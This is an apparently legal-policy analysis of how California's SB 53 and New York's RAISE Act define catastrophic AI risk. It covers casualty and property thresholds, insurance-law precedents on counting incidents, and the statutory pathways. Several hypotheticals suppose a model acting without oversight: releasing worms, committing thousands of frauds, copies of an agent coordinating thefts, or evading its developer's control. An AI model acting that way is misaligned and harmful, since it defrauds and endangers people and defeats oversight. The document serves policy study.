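Cyberattacks can cause deaths indirectly. If a model shuts down a hospital network or part of the power grid, patients may die because an ambulance has to drive farther or a home ventilator loses power. The statutory wording is broad enough to include these deaths because a material contribution to a death is enough, even if the attack itself injures no one.

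The number of deaths caused by an outage can be hard to prove. Suppose a region normally has 400 deaths in a fortnight and has 460 during an outage. Statisticians could estimate 60 excess deaths, with a margin of error, without being able to identify anyone the outage killed. Death certificates might attribute only 15 deaths to it. A developer could reasonably use excess deaths when estimating risk in advance, but after a real outage it might insist on counting only identified victims, and the statute doesn't settle which method is right.

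### How nuclear law defines the injuries that count

US nuclear law has had a much more specific casualty threshold since 1968. It helps determine whether an accident is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that it is, people claiming compensation don't have to prove the plant's operator was negligent, though they must still prove their injury and what caused it.

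eCFR's *Criterion II—Substantial damages to persons offsite or property offsite* (1968) sets the human threshold at five people. They must have been outside the site, and they must have died or gone to hospital within 30 days. They must also show "objective clinical evidence of physical injury" from the radioactive, toxic, explosive or other hazardous properties of the nuclear material. This wording excludes most of the hard cases above. A cancer that appears ten years later is too late, and a patient who dies of a heart attack during an evacuation was not injured by the material.

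Offsite damage can meet the criterion instead of the human count, either if it totals $5 million or if 50 or more people each suffer at least $5,000 in damage and their combined damage reaches $1 million. NRC's *Determination of extraordinary nuclear occurrence* (1968) also requires the NRC to find a substantial release of material or radiation, under a separate criterion, before an accident counts as extraordinary.

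The nuclear definition of injury would work reasonably well for a chemical attack. Sarin blocks cholinesterase, an enzyme that doctors can measure in the blood. Of the 18 patients Suzuki and colleagues describe, 17 had low levels. If the same share of all 58 patients admitted in Matsumoto did, about 55 would have had objective evidence of injury. Adding the seven dead would bring the total to 62, still above the threshold of 51, and investigators could have established this from hospital records within weeks.

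Arguments continued despite the precise wording. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, residents sought compensation for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values. In 1980 the commission ruled that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence because too little radiation had escaped (decision attached to a later letter, NRC 2000). The highest dose anyone received was probably about 75 millirem, while the release criterion was tens of rems (a rem is 1,000 millirem). The commission made no finding on damages, but it doubted that Congress had meant to include indirect damages such as mental suffering.

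The commission also conceded that the damage criterion needed improvement, and in 1985 it proposed several alternatives. None won clear support in the 27 letters it received, and in 2000 it withdrew them and kept the original criteria. The nuclear rule still has an advantage over SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because one public body decides whether an event qualifies. Under the AI laws, each developer judges first, using its own idea of a serious injury. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to define the term and so reduce the differences. California's Office of Emergency Services has a narrower power over federal reporting standards.

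### Is a low, simple count a good idea?

The best argument for the fifty-casualty threshold is that real attacks with terrible weapons often kill few people. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* calls the attack the largest by terrorists on civilians with a military nerve agent in modern times, yet the attack killed fewer than 15 people. A threshold of 1,000 deaths would exclude every attack in the table above, and a developer could then argue that past attacks gave it little reason to worry about chemical weapons.

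The number of victims also depends on things that have little to do with the model, such as the weather, the ventilation and how quickly the victims get help. A model that can guide someone through making sarin creates a risk of both 12 deaths and 1,200. Since developers have to set capability thresholds before they know how anyone will use the model, it makes sense to start from the smaller outcome. Setting the line too low also does only modest harm in a disclosure law.

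A simple count also helps because people can check it against hospital and police records without first agreeing on how many injuries are as bad as a death. But this advantage is limited while "serious injury" has no definition. One honest analyst could count 20 casualties in the Matsumoto sarin attack and another could count 65, which would put the same event on opposite sides of the threshold.

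The main objection is that the threshold doesn't distinguish between harms once they pass 50 people. An attack that puts 51 people in hospital for a few days counts the same as a pandemic that kills 50 million. An estimate of the chance of crossing the threshold also ignores this difference. This could distort a company's priorities. If the company measures success by the number of qualifying incidents avoided, a safeguard that prevents ten small chemical attacks looks ten times better than one that prevents a single engineered pandemic.

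Both legislatures seem to have wanted developers to consider scale, because the findings in each law call for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But the definition gives developers no way to express scale. A developer can make up for this in its frontier AI framework by reserving its highest capability tier and strictest safeguards for models that might help cause a pandemic, but neither law requires the tiers to correspond to numbers of victims.

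## Counting money: more than one billion dollars of property damage or loss

An incident that hurts nobody can still meet the threshold if it causes more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". Both laws define property as "tangible or intangible property", so the term covers software and bank balances as well as buildings. Neither law defines damage or loss, and neither mentions lost profits, business interruption, ransom, clean-up or the cost of responding to an attack. Those items often make up most of the cost of a large cyberattack.

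The definition doesn't limit whose property counts. The owner could be a bank, a city or the AI developer, and the property could be anywhere in the world. Losses to different owners add up if they arise from a single incident. There is no rule on whether to subtract insurance payouts or stolen money that police later recover. A developer probably should not subtract insurance, because a payout compensates the owner of a burned factory but doesn't reduce the damage to it.

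Courts in California and New York have dealt with similar questions in disputes over insurance, negligence and electronic records. None of the decisions below interprets SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so applying them to either law is inference.

### Data and other intangible property

In November 1999, Ward General Insurance Services was updating its database when human error crashed the system and destroyed the records it used to service clients' policies. The company claimed $53,586.83 for restoring the data and $209,442.80 for lost income, productivity, commissions and profits. Its insurer paid $5,000 and refused the rest because the policy covered only "direct physical loss". In *Ward General Insurance Services, Inc. v. Employers Fire Insurance*, Ikola (2003) sided with the insurer, reasoning that the company had lost nothing physical because the stored information was a sequence of ones and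 zeros that can be erased without harming the disk.

The case depended on the word "physical", which does not appear in the AI laws' property test. Ikola treated data as intangible, and both AI laws expressly include intangible property. If a model acting alone wiped a bank's records, the loss would therefore almost certainly count, even if no disk was damaged.

The data is harder to value. A company with good backups might spend $5 million restoring records worth $2 billion to it. Restoration cost seems the better measure of the loss when the data can be recovered, and the data's full value when it can't. A developer estimating this risk therefore has to judge how good the victims' backups are, though it may know very little about them.

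New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has accepted that taking electronic records can be conversion, roughly the civil counterpart of theft. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mut. Ins. Co* (2007), it allowed Louis Thyroff, an insurance agent, to sue Nationwide for allegedly taking his information when it reclaimed a computer he had leased from the company. The court limited its ruling to the kind of data at issue, which Judge Victoria Graffeo described as "indistinguishable from printed documents", according to Legal Newsline's *New York High Court answers conversion question*, so the case is a weaker guide to source code or model weights.

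Copying is harder still, because the owner keeps the original. Suppose a model steals the formula for a drug, and the formula is worth $3 billion only while it stays secret. The company still has its files, but they have lost most of their value. Ikola cites a Minnesota decision that misappropriating trade secrets kept in ring binders was not damage to *tangible* property. Since SB 53 and the RAISE Act also cover intangible property and list theft among the relevant crimes, a court could well treat the lost secrecy as a loss of property. But it might instead decide that the company had lost only future profits.

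An attack can also disrupt computers without destroying or copying anything. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a man who sent mass emails to Intel's employees had not unlawfully interfered with the company's property, because the emails neither damaged nor impaired its computers. The court classed the employees' lost working time as consequential economic damage. By analogy, a model that wastes $1 billion of staff time with spam has not damaged property, but one that makes servers unusable probably has. If servers worth $1.2 billion are down for a week and then work normally, the damage is surely the cost of repairs, and perhaps the lost week of use, rather than their full value.

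### Lost income

The most relevant California ruling on lost income concerns a gas leak. In October 2015, an underground storage facility near the Los Angeles suburb of Porter Ranch began leaking, and the gas company took four months to control it. About 15,000 people moved out, and local businesses lost many of their customers. The businesses that sued alleged no injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Cuéllar (2019) called their lost earnings "purely economic losses" and held that the businesses could not recover them in a negligence suit. The opinion cites a New York decision that uses the same concept.

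California courts have made a similar distinction in insurance cases. An entertainment company tried to claim for business it lost when it had to close venues during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Endeavor Operating Company B323865 Opinion* (2023), the California Court of Appeal followed the majority of earlier cases, which required direct physical loss or damage to property for a policyholder to recover. The state's Supreme Court took broadly the same view of pandemic claims in 2024.

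These cases suggest that income lost without any damage to property does not count toward the $1 billion, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the court in the gas leak case worried about limitless liability and about where to draw the line between businesses that could sue and those that could not. That worry has less force here because crossing SB 53's threshold does not require anyone to pay compensation. Second, SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, as the text in AGORA shows. Still, even a liberal reading has to start from the statute's words, and few people would describe a restaurant's missing customers as damage to property.

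It is less clear whether income lost because of property damage counts. Suppose a model destroys $600 million of equipment in a factory, which then loses $700 million in profits before it can reopen. Cuéllar quotes a legal scholar's observation that economic loss resulting from some other kind of injury may be recoverable, so a court awarding compensation might include both sums, for a total of $1.3 billion. But the AI laws count damage *to* property, and the lost profits are not damage to the equipment. On this narrower reading, which fits the text better, the total is $600 million and the incident does not qualify. A cautious developer could still estimate both totals.

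The older phrase "rights in money or property" better supported the broader reading. If an attack on a payment system makes an insurer pay a clinic three months late, the clinic gets all its money, but the attack has interfered with its right to be paid on time. New York's December 2025 law also referred to "damages", which often means the compensation a court awards and can therefore include lost profits. The current wording uses neither "rights in money or property" nor "damages".

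California also dropped property damage from one of its incident-reporting rules. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft would have required a developer to report a loss of control that damaged rights in money or property, with no minimum sum. The enacted rule on loss of control requires death or bodily injury. If a developer lost control of a model and it destroyed $900 million of equipment without injuring anyone, the incident would fall outside both that rule and the definition of catastrophic risk.

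### Falls in value

Neither state counts a loss in the value of equity, which mainly means company shares. New York's exclusion has its own section, 1423, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Without the exclusion, an incident might have qualified because of a market reaction alone. A 1 percent drop in the share price of a $500 billion company reduces its value by $5 billion, and the price may recover within a week.

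The exclusion covers a fall in the shares' value but not their theft. If a model transferred $2 billion of shares out of a pension fund's account, the fund would lose the shares themselves, and that loss would probably count.

Neither law excludes losses in the value of bonds, houses or cryptocurrencies. A lawyer could argue that these losses count, because otherwise the legislatures would not have needed to exclude equity. For example, if an attack contaminates a neighbourhood and 10,000 undamaged homes just outside it each lose $150,000 in market value, the total loss is $1.5 billion.

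There is a decent argument against counting those homes. The California Court of Appeal (2018) rejected an insurance claim by a wine collector, David Doyle, who had bought counterfeit bottles. It agreed that he had suffered a financial loss but found "no loss to his covered property", since nothing had happened to the wine. By the same logic, a fall in the price of an undamaged house would not count as property damage or loss. The legislatures may have excluded equity only to remove doubt about the most obvious case.

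### Ransom, stolen money and response costs

Stolen money almost certainly counts. New York's General Construction Law, which supplies default meanings for the state's statutes, defines property to include real and personal property (New York State Senate's *Property* (2014)), and personal property to include money and "things in action" (New York State Senate's *Property, personal* (2014)). California's Civil Code has a similar list (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*), although SB 53's definition is in a different code. A thing in action is a right to recover money or other personal property through a court (OpenJurist's *Cal. Civ. Code § [953.]*). A bank balance is an example because it is a debt the bank owes its customer, so emptying an account destroys property even though no banknotes move.

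A ransom probably counts for the same reason. The victim hands over money because of a threat, and extortion is one of the crimes on the statutory list. The fact that a company chose to pay probably doesn't change this, since nearly everyone who pays an extortionist makes the same kind of choice.

Response costs vary in how closely they relate to property damage. The cost of rebuilding a wiped server or decontaminating a building is a normal measure of damage to the property. Writing to customers whose data has leaked, hiring lawyers and answering regulators are also costs of the incident, but they don't repair anything. Money that other companies spend to protect themselves against a similar attack is even less closely related to the damage. Companies often record several of these costs on one line of their accounts, which makes it hard to apply the threshold to a real incident.

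### Four large cyber losses

Four well-known attacks show how much these distinctions matter. People carried out all four, and the accounts of the attacks do not attribute the harm to AI, so they are examples only of the size of the loss. The figures are rounded and come from the companies involved or from public estimates. None of these sources separates costs into the statutory categories.

| Incident | Headline cost | Plainly damage to or loss of property | More than $1 billion in property? |
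|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion worldwide | Wiped computers and data, with no reliable total | Probably |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion | A $22 million ransom, plus an unknown share of $2.2 billion in response costs | Unclear |
| Bybit, 2025 | About $1.5 billion | All of it | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About £1.9 billion, or $2.5 billion | Repairs to computer systems, probably a few hundred million dollars at most | Probably not |

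The simplest case is the theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025. Hackers stole tokens worth about $1.5 billion, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The tokens are intangible property, and the exchange lost them. The only difficulty is deciding when to value them. If the price had fallen by a third before the loss was calculated, the same tokens would have been worth $1 billion, and the threshold requires more than that. The value at the time of the theft is the more sensible measure, because otherwise an incident could stop qualifying when the price changed.

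NotPetya was malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and made computers around the world unusable. The White House roughly estimated the total cost at $10 billion. The drug company Merck, one of the largest victims, reported about $260 million in lost sales for 2017 and about $285 million in manufacturing and clean-up costs after some insurance payments. The lost sales probably don't count as property damage or loss, and some of the manufacturing and clean-up costs may not either. But if the White House estimate is roughly right, repairs and destroyed data would need to make up only a tenth of the worldwide cost to reach $1 billion.

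The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, is a much less clear case. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put the cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, of which about $2.2 billion was direct response costs and about $0.9 billion was business disruption. The company's chief executive told Congress that it had paid a $22 million ransom. If the ransom counts and the business disruption doesn't, the attack passes the billion-dollar threshold only if at least about 45 percent of the response costs were for repairing systems and data. UnitedHealth's published totals don't show that share. They also leave out most of the harm to doctors and hospitals that waited weeks for payment, which the phrase "rights in money" might have covered.

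Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, stopped production for about five weeks after an attack in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber incidents by their economic effect, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations. Most of the cost came from cars the company didn't build and parts its suppliers didn't sell. The carmaker reported £196 million (roughly $260 million) in exceptional costs from the attack for the quarter that ended in September. Even if all of that was for repairs, it is about a quarter of the threshold. An attack like this would therefore probably not qualify, although the theft of tokens from a single exchange would.

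That is an odd result for a law about catastrophes, and anyone who thinks the property test should reflect economic harm in general has good reason to find the current wording too narrow. But property damage is a smaller and more stable quantity than lost income, which is hard to measure and easy to count twice. If a carmaker's suppliers lose sales and then cut their own orders, adding up everyone's missing revenue counts some of the same output several times. The factory may also make up some of the lost output later by working overtime.

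### Comparing the dollar threshold with the casualty threshold

Neither law treats the casualty and dollar thresholds as equivalent, so dividing $1 billion by 50 people does not show that the two states value a life at $20 million. When California lowered its casualty figure from 100 to 50, the result of this calculation doubled from $10 million a person, although the $1 billion had not changed.

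The comparison is still useful for seeing which threshold is stricter. US agencies use a value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and would each pay $137 to remove it. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Department of Transportation uses for 2024. The department raises this value regularly, and it values injuries at a fraction of it, depending on their severity.

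| Harm to 51 people | Fraction of the value of a statistical life | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | $699 million |
| Critical injuries | 0.593 | $414 million |
| Severe injuries | 0.266 | $186 million |
| Serious injuries | 0.105 | $73 million |
| Moderate injuries | 0.047 | $33 million |

By this measure, the casualty threshold is lower than the dollar threshold even if all 51 victims die. Reaching $1 billion would take 73 deaths or about 695 serious injuries. The gap may be wider, because a simple broken arm is usually only a "moderate" injury on the department's scale but might be a "serious injury" under the AI laws. If it is, 51 such injuries, which the department would value at $33 million, could meet the casualty threshold, while $900 million in property damage without injuries would not meet the dollar threshold.

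There are good reasons for setting the property threshold higher. Owners can insure or rebuild much of what they lose, and a very large company can absorb a loss that would ruin a small town. The value of a statistical life is also a poor tool for judging a massacre, because it measures what people would pay to avoid small risks to themselves and leaves out the fear and political disruption that often follow an attack. The calculation shows that the AI laws are more sensitive to casualties than to property damage, but it doesn't establish how large that difference should be.

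The two tests also leave a gap. Suppose an incident kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. At the department's value, the deaths add $548 million, for a total of about $1.45 billion. That is more than twice the value of 51 deaths, yet the incident meets neither threshold because the laws provide no way to combine deaths and property damage. A developer that wanted to rank its risks by overall harm would have to do so separately.

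Inflation will narrow the difference between the thresholds. At 3 percent a year, the dollar threshold will fall to about $744 million in today's money after ten years, or $14.9 million per person, down from $20 million. The value of a statistical life tends to rise faster than prices, because people pay more for safety as they get richer. If it grows by 1 percent a year on top of inflation, 51 deaths will be worth about $772 million in today's money after ten years, slightly more than the dollar threshold, while 51 serious injuries will be worth about $81 million.

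## The single-incident requirement

Under both laws, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm arises "from a single incident involving a frontier model" doing one of three listed things. Neither law defines "single" or "incident", although their meaning can determine whether $2 billion of losses counts in full or not at all.

### Whether the phrase covers casualties as well as money

The definition gives the casualty figure, then the dollar figure, then the words "arising from a single incident". Neither AGORA's copy of SB 53 nor the bill that the New York State Senate printed has a comma before "arising", so a reader could take the phrase to modify only the property damage. On that reading, 51 deaths would count even if they happened one at a time over several years.

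Published summaries seem to differ on whether "in a single incident" applies to both the casualty and dollar figures. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds a comma before the phrase, which makes it cover both. The newsletter article *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* puts its comma after the casualty figure instead, so the phrase seems to cover only the dollar figure.

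Courts have two competing rules for interpreting a phrase at the end of a list. Under the last-antecedent rule, the phrase modifies only the words just before it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lockhart v. United States* (2016). Avondale Lockhart faced a ten-year minimum sentence for possessing child pornography if he already had a state conviction for one of three kinds of offence. The federal law listed aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, and "abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". Lockhart's earlier conviction was for sexually abusing an adult. According to SCOTUSblog's *Lockhart v. United States*, the court decided six to two that "involving a minor or ward" modified only the last item, so the minimum applied to him.

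LawProse's *Last-Antecedent Canon vs. Series-Qualifier Canon* contrasts the last-antecedent rule with the series-qualifier rule, under which the closing phrase modifies every item. Justice Elena Kagan argued in her Lockhart dissent that people ordinarily speak and write this way. Five years later, the Supreme Court applied the series-qualifier rule in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), which concerned a federal law on equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". The Court held that the closing phrase applied to storing as well as producing. It gave some weight to the comma before "using", but the AI laws have no comma in the equivalent place.

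Grammar alone slightly favours the narrower reading but doesn't settle the question. The Lockhart majority accepted that other signs of meaning can overcome the last-antecedent rule, in a passage that Hawkins (2016) quotes. In that case the other signs supported the rule, because the list closely followed the headings of a chapter of federal criminal law. In the AI laws they count against it.

The three listed pathways are part of the same phrase as the single-incident requirement. The incident must involve a frontier model "doing any of the following", and the list comes next. If the phrase doesn't apply to casualties, the pathways don't either. A developer would then have to assess any foreseeable and material risk of its model contributing to 51 serious injuries, including injuries from wrong drug doses that a hospital's chatbot recommended over five years. The pathways would apply only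 to property damage, so the law would list murder and assault merely as ways of damaging property.

It is very unlikely that either legislature meant that. California's findings give biological attacks as an example of a catastrophic risk, and such attacks harm people far more than property. The federal cases don't bind state courts interpreting state statutes, but state courts use similar rules and would almost certainly apply the phrase to both figures.

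### How insurance law counts events

Insurance policies often set limits and deductibles for each "occurrence" or "accident", so courts have spent decades deciding whether several losses make up one event. The law firm Simpson Thacher describes three approaches. The first groups all losses with the same main cause. The second counts one accident for each person harmed. The third, the "unfortunate event" test, groups losses that are close in time and place and belong to one chain of causes, with no intervening agents or factors.

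Counting each victim as a separate incident can't work for the AI laws, because no incident could then harm more than 50 people. The remaining options are the common-cause test and the unfortunate-event test.

New York's highest court chose the unfortunate-event test in 1959, in a case about two walls in adjacent buildings that collapsed 50 minutes apart during heavy rain. The court counted two accidents, even though the same rain fell on both walls. In a later case, a car hit an oncoming vehicle, ricocheted and hit another more than 100 feet away. The court counted one occurrence, and vLex's *Chapter Three* explains that the court contrasted the collisions with the 50-minute gap between the wall collapses.

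Injuries can fail the test even when there is a strong argument that they share a cause. In *Appalachian Insurance Company v. General Electric Company* (Graffeo, 2007), the court considered whether General Electric could group the claims of many people exposed to asbestos in its turbines. The turbines stood at more than 22,000 sites, and the exposures took place over decades, according to Mondaq's *New York High Court Links Number of Occurrences to Individual Asbestos Exposure*. The court refused to group the claims because the exposures had so little in common in when, where and for how long they happened.

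### The World Trade Center

The best-known dispute of this kind followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Silverstein Properties, which had recently leased the World Trade Center, had insured it with about two dozen companies for a total of roughly $3.5 billion per occurrence. The loss was much larger, so the insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two.

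Only one of the insurers had issued a final policy by the day of the attacks, so the number of occurrences depended on which draft wording each insurer had accepted. Walker (2003), in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, considered two versions. The form that Silverstein's broker had circulated grouped all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes", regardless of the time or area involved. Walker held that two planes crashing sixteen minutes apart under one coordinated plan were at least a series of similar causes, so the attacks were one occurrence under that form and a jury did not need to decide the question.

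The insurer Travelers had a form that did not define "occurrence". Walker held that, under that wording, a jury could reasonably find either two separate crashes or "a single, continuous, planned event".

Two juries then counted the attack differently for different insurers. One found a single occurrence under the broker's form. The other found two occurrences for nine insurers that had relied on the Travelers form, a verdict worth up to $1.1 billion more to Silverstein, according to Pasich (2005), in *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*. An appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006, which entitled Silverstein to about $4.6 billion in all, as Claims Journal (2006) reported.

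Like the Travelers form, SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the key term undefined. California's July 2025 draft was closer to the broker's form because it also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", but the legislature deleted those words. In *ExxonMobil Corp. v Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's, London*, a New York court refused to read grouping language into a contract when the parties could easily have written it. The argument against reading in such language is stronger when a legislature has deleted it from a draft.

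The most useful precedent for the AI laws may be a smaller case that Walker discusses, *Newmont Mines*. Heavy snow brought down two parts of a roof several days apart. The judge told the jury to find one occurrence if the collapse was "a single, continuous event or incident", and two if the collapses were separate incidents without a causal link. The jury found two. That instruction is close to the statutory wording, and asking whether earlier harms led to later ones is a workable test for any series of harms.

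These cases are only analogies. Walker declined to apply liability insurance rules to property insurance because the two protect different interests, and a disclosure law has yet another purpose. SB 53 requires courts to read it liberally, which favours grouping harms in doubtful cases because grouping leads to more disclosure.

### Three kinds of AI incident

The table applies the two remaining approaches to hypothetical cases in which a model acts without meaningful human oversight. In each case, the losses are all property losses and total more than $1 billion.

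| Case | Total loss | By common cause | By closeness in time, place and causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worm spreads to 4,000 firms in three days and costs each $500,000 | $2 billion | One incident | Probably one |
| One model commits 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each over a year | $2 billion | Arguably one | Almost certainly many |
| 1,000 copies of an agent follow a shared plan and each steals $1.5 million on the same night | $1.5 billion | One incident | Probably one |
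| 1,000 copies of an agent each steal $1.5 million at different times in a year, without communicating | $1.5 billion | Arguably one | Probably many |

A worm is the easiest case to count as a single incident because each infection leads to the next, much as the first collision led to the second in the ricochet case. Its victims may be on different continents, but they all belong to one causal chain that lasts a few days. Ordinary usage also supports grouping them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, includes the NotPetya worm among several "major incidents" and gives one figure, $3 billion, for its insured losses worldwide.

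The worm becomes harder to classify if the model keeps revising it. Suppose the first version does $600 million of damage before firms install a fix. Two months later the model releases a rewritten version that does another $600 million. If the second release is a separate incident, neither incident reaches the threshold.

The 10,000 frauds are the clearest example of a large harm that the definition probably misses. Theft by false pretense is on the list of crimes, and the total loss is twice the $1 billion threshold. But each fraud accounts for only $200,000, so a single incident would have to include at least 5,001 of them to exceed the threshold. If the model works at a steady pace, that means treating more than six months of fraud as one incident.

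The unfortunate-event test makes that difficult. The frauds have different victims in different places, and deceiving one victim doesn't cause the next to pay. New York's highest court has been reluctant to group repeated wrongs even when the offender and victim stay the same. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. National Union Fire Insurance*, the majority found that a priest's abuse of one child over more than six years was several occurrences. Judge Graffeo, dissenting in part, would have treated it as one. She also cited a California decision that counted one occurrence for each child when the same man had abused several.

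The number of victims isn't decisive, however. In *Mt. McKinley Ins. Co. v Corning Inc*, insurers asked New York courts to rule early that each of thousands of claims was a separate occurrence, and the courts refused to do so before the parties had finished gathering evidence. If a model broke into a payroll company and diverted 10,000 salary payments with one command, the thefts would surely be a single incident.

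A prosecutor could argue that all 10,000 frauds have a common cause, one model following one instruction. But it is hard to know how far back to trace the cause. The developer's decision to release the model is a cause of everything the model does, and if that decision were the incident, the word "single" would exclude almost nothing. Walker quotes an earlier ruling that courts should look at the event that creates the liability, "not some point further back in the causal chain". The AI laws also describe the incident as one in which a model is doing something on the list, which suggests that the incident is the model's conduct, not its release.

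When many copies of an agent cause harm, whether they coordinated matters more to the single-incident requirement than how many there were. Both laws refer to "a frontier model", and copies that run on the same weights are most naturally read as one model. If the copies divide up targets and attack on the same night, they resemble the hijackers of 2001. If they never communicate but share a flaw that makes each misbehave, they are more like the asbestos in the turbines, which had one maker but harmed people separately.

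The hardest case is a coordinated campaign that lasts for months. A court would want to know whether the copies shared a plan and whether one theft supplied the passwords or money for the next. The developer would often hold the logs needed to establish this, but it would also have a reason to favor counting the harm as many incidents.

### What a developer can leave out

The single-incident requirement excludes more than fraud. If a model gives expert help to 20 unconnected people, and each uses a chemical weapon that seriously injures five others, none of the attacks qualifies, even though they injure 100 people in total. The small attacks are still evidence about the risk of a large one.

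That link is weaker for fraud. Deceiving thousands of small businesses takes different abilities from emptying a cryptocurrency exchange, so a developer could expect a great deal of fraud and still reasonably conclude that a billion-dollar theft was unlikely. The developer could then cover fraud only briefly in its assessment of catastrophic risk. If the frauds happened and injured nobody, it probably wouldn't have to report them as critical safety incidents. Forecasts of yearly losses don't help much with the statutory question, because a yearly total can exceed $1 billion even when no single incident does.

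Slow social damage is even further from the definition. If people gradually stop trusting the news, or come to depend on AI for decisions they once made themselves, there may be no incident at all. Deleting the word "single" would not cover these harms, because they don't usually involve a weapon, a listed crime, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and they are hard to express as injuries or property losses. Of the harms in this section, the change would mainly cover the frauds and the small attacks.

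### The argument about accumulated harm

Some researchers think gradual harm could be as dangerous as any single disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, which are sudden catastrophes such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, smaller problems such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption build up and make each other worse. Society becomes so fragile that a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

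If Kasirzadeh is right, counting the harm from single incidents puts too much weight on the final shock. That shock would have a date and a death toll, but much of the danger would have built up over the preceding years. The shock might even be a drought or a bank failure in which no AI model was involved, so an assessment under SB 53 could miss AI's contribution completely.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over economies and governments without a sudden shock. It argues that these institutions serve people partly because they depend on them to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI takes over those roles, institutions need people less, and people have less power to correct them. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in another. For example, people who no longer earn wages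 may have less political power to demand a share of the wealth. All this could happen even if every AI system involved obeyed its user and broke no law.

Both arguments are about how harms might combine in the future, and there is no known case of AI bringing down a society in this way. That makes the probability uncertain, but it doesn't suggest the harm would be small. The same uncertainty applies to several of the sudden catastrophes that the laws cover.

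The main defence of the single-incident requirement is practical. A developer can test whether its model helps a novice make a nerve agent, but has no comparable test for whether the model will weaken democracy in ten years. Responsibility for a single incident is also easier to trace. If one model attacks a power grid, investigators can ask which company trained it, whereas a decline in public trust may involve dozens of companies and many causes other than AI.

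Reporting also requires a bounded event. Both states require an incident report to include a date, and their deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or reasonably believes one has occurred. It is hard to see when a 72-hour deadline would start for a change that takes a decade.

Defenders can add that other laws deal with diffuse harm. This is fairly convincing for the 10,000 frauds, since fraud and consumer protection laws don't require a billion-dollar loss, although it may be hard to find a person who intended the frauds if the model acted alone. The argument is much less convincing for slow social damage. Trout says tort law handles diffuse harms badly, because it is often unclear who caused them and the victims may barely notice. His example is the decline of American newsrooms, which involved online advertising, social media algorithms and changing business models all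 at once.

The two gaps need different remedies. Legislators could cover the frauds by restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" or by adding a separate yearly limit for linked crimes. The broker's form in the World Trade Center case shows that a couple of sentences can be enough. Accumulated social harm probably needs a public body that monitors the combined effects of many companies' models, since no developer can see those effects by assessing only its own models.

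## The three listed pathways and the exclusions

To qualify, a single incident that injures enough people or destroys enough property must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

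In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, the three pathways describe the incident that causes the harm, so a catastrophic risk must involve one of them and also meet the casualty or dollar threshold. Published summaries often get this wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the three pathways and a contribution to 50 or more casualties or at least $1 billion in damages as four separate kinds of catastrophic risk, joined by "or". Jon Iwry's *What California's New AI Safety Law Means for Developers*, from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, has nearly the same list. On that reading, an unsupervised agent that stole $500 would have created a catastrophic risk, and so would a model whose bad engineering advice brought down a building with 60 people inside, but neither case meets the actual definition.

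### Help with weapons

SB 53 doesn't define "expert-level assistance". The phrase could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help so advanced that only an expert would need it. Suppose a biology student asks a model why a dangerous culture keeps dying, and the model correctly identifies the problem. Without the model, the student would have needed an experienced microbiologist, so the answer counts as expert-level under the first reading. It might not count under the second, since a microbiologist would find the problem elementary. The first reading makes more sense, because giving a novice expert help creates a new danger, while an expert could probably have managed without the model.

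The help must concern the "creation or release" of a weapon. That clearly covers making a nerve agent and spreading it through a building. Advice on which train is most crowded is less clearly covered, though it arguably helps with release. New York's repealed law covered the "creation or use" of a weapon, according to the New York State Senate's text, and "use" would have more clearly covered choosing a target.

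The weapons pathway doesn't list guns or ordinary explosives. If a model guides someone through building a fertilizer truck bomb that kills 90 people, that pathway almost certainly doesn't apply. A fertilizer bomb is made of chemicals, but "chemical weapon" normally means one that poisons its victims. The attack would then have to fall under another pathway, and none applies if the bomber does the work himself.

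### Cyberattacks and crimes without human oversight

The autonomous-conduct pathway applies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Any one of the three, if meaningful, takes the conduct outside the pathway. This is hard to apply because human involvement comes in degrees. A criminal might approve every command an agent runs, or might only name a target and let the agent do the rest overnight.

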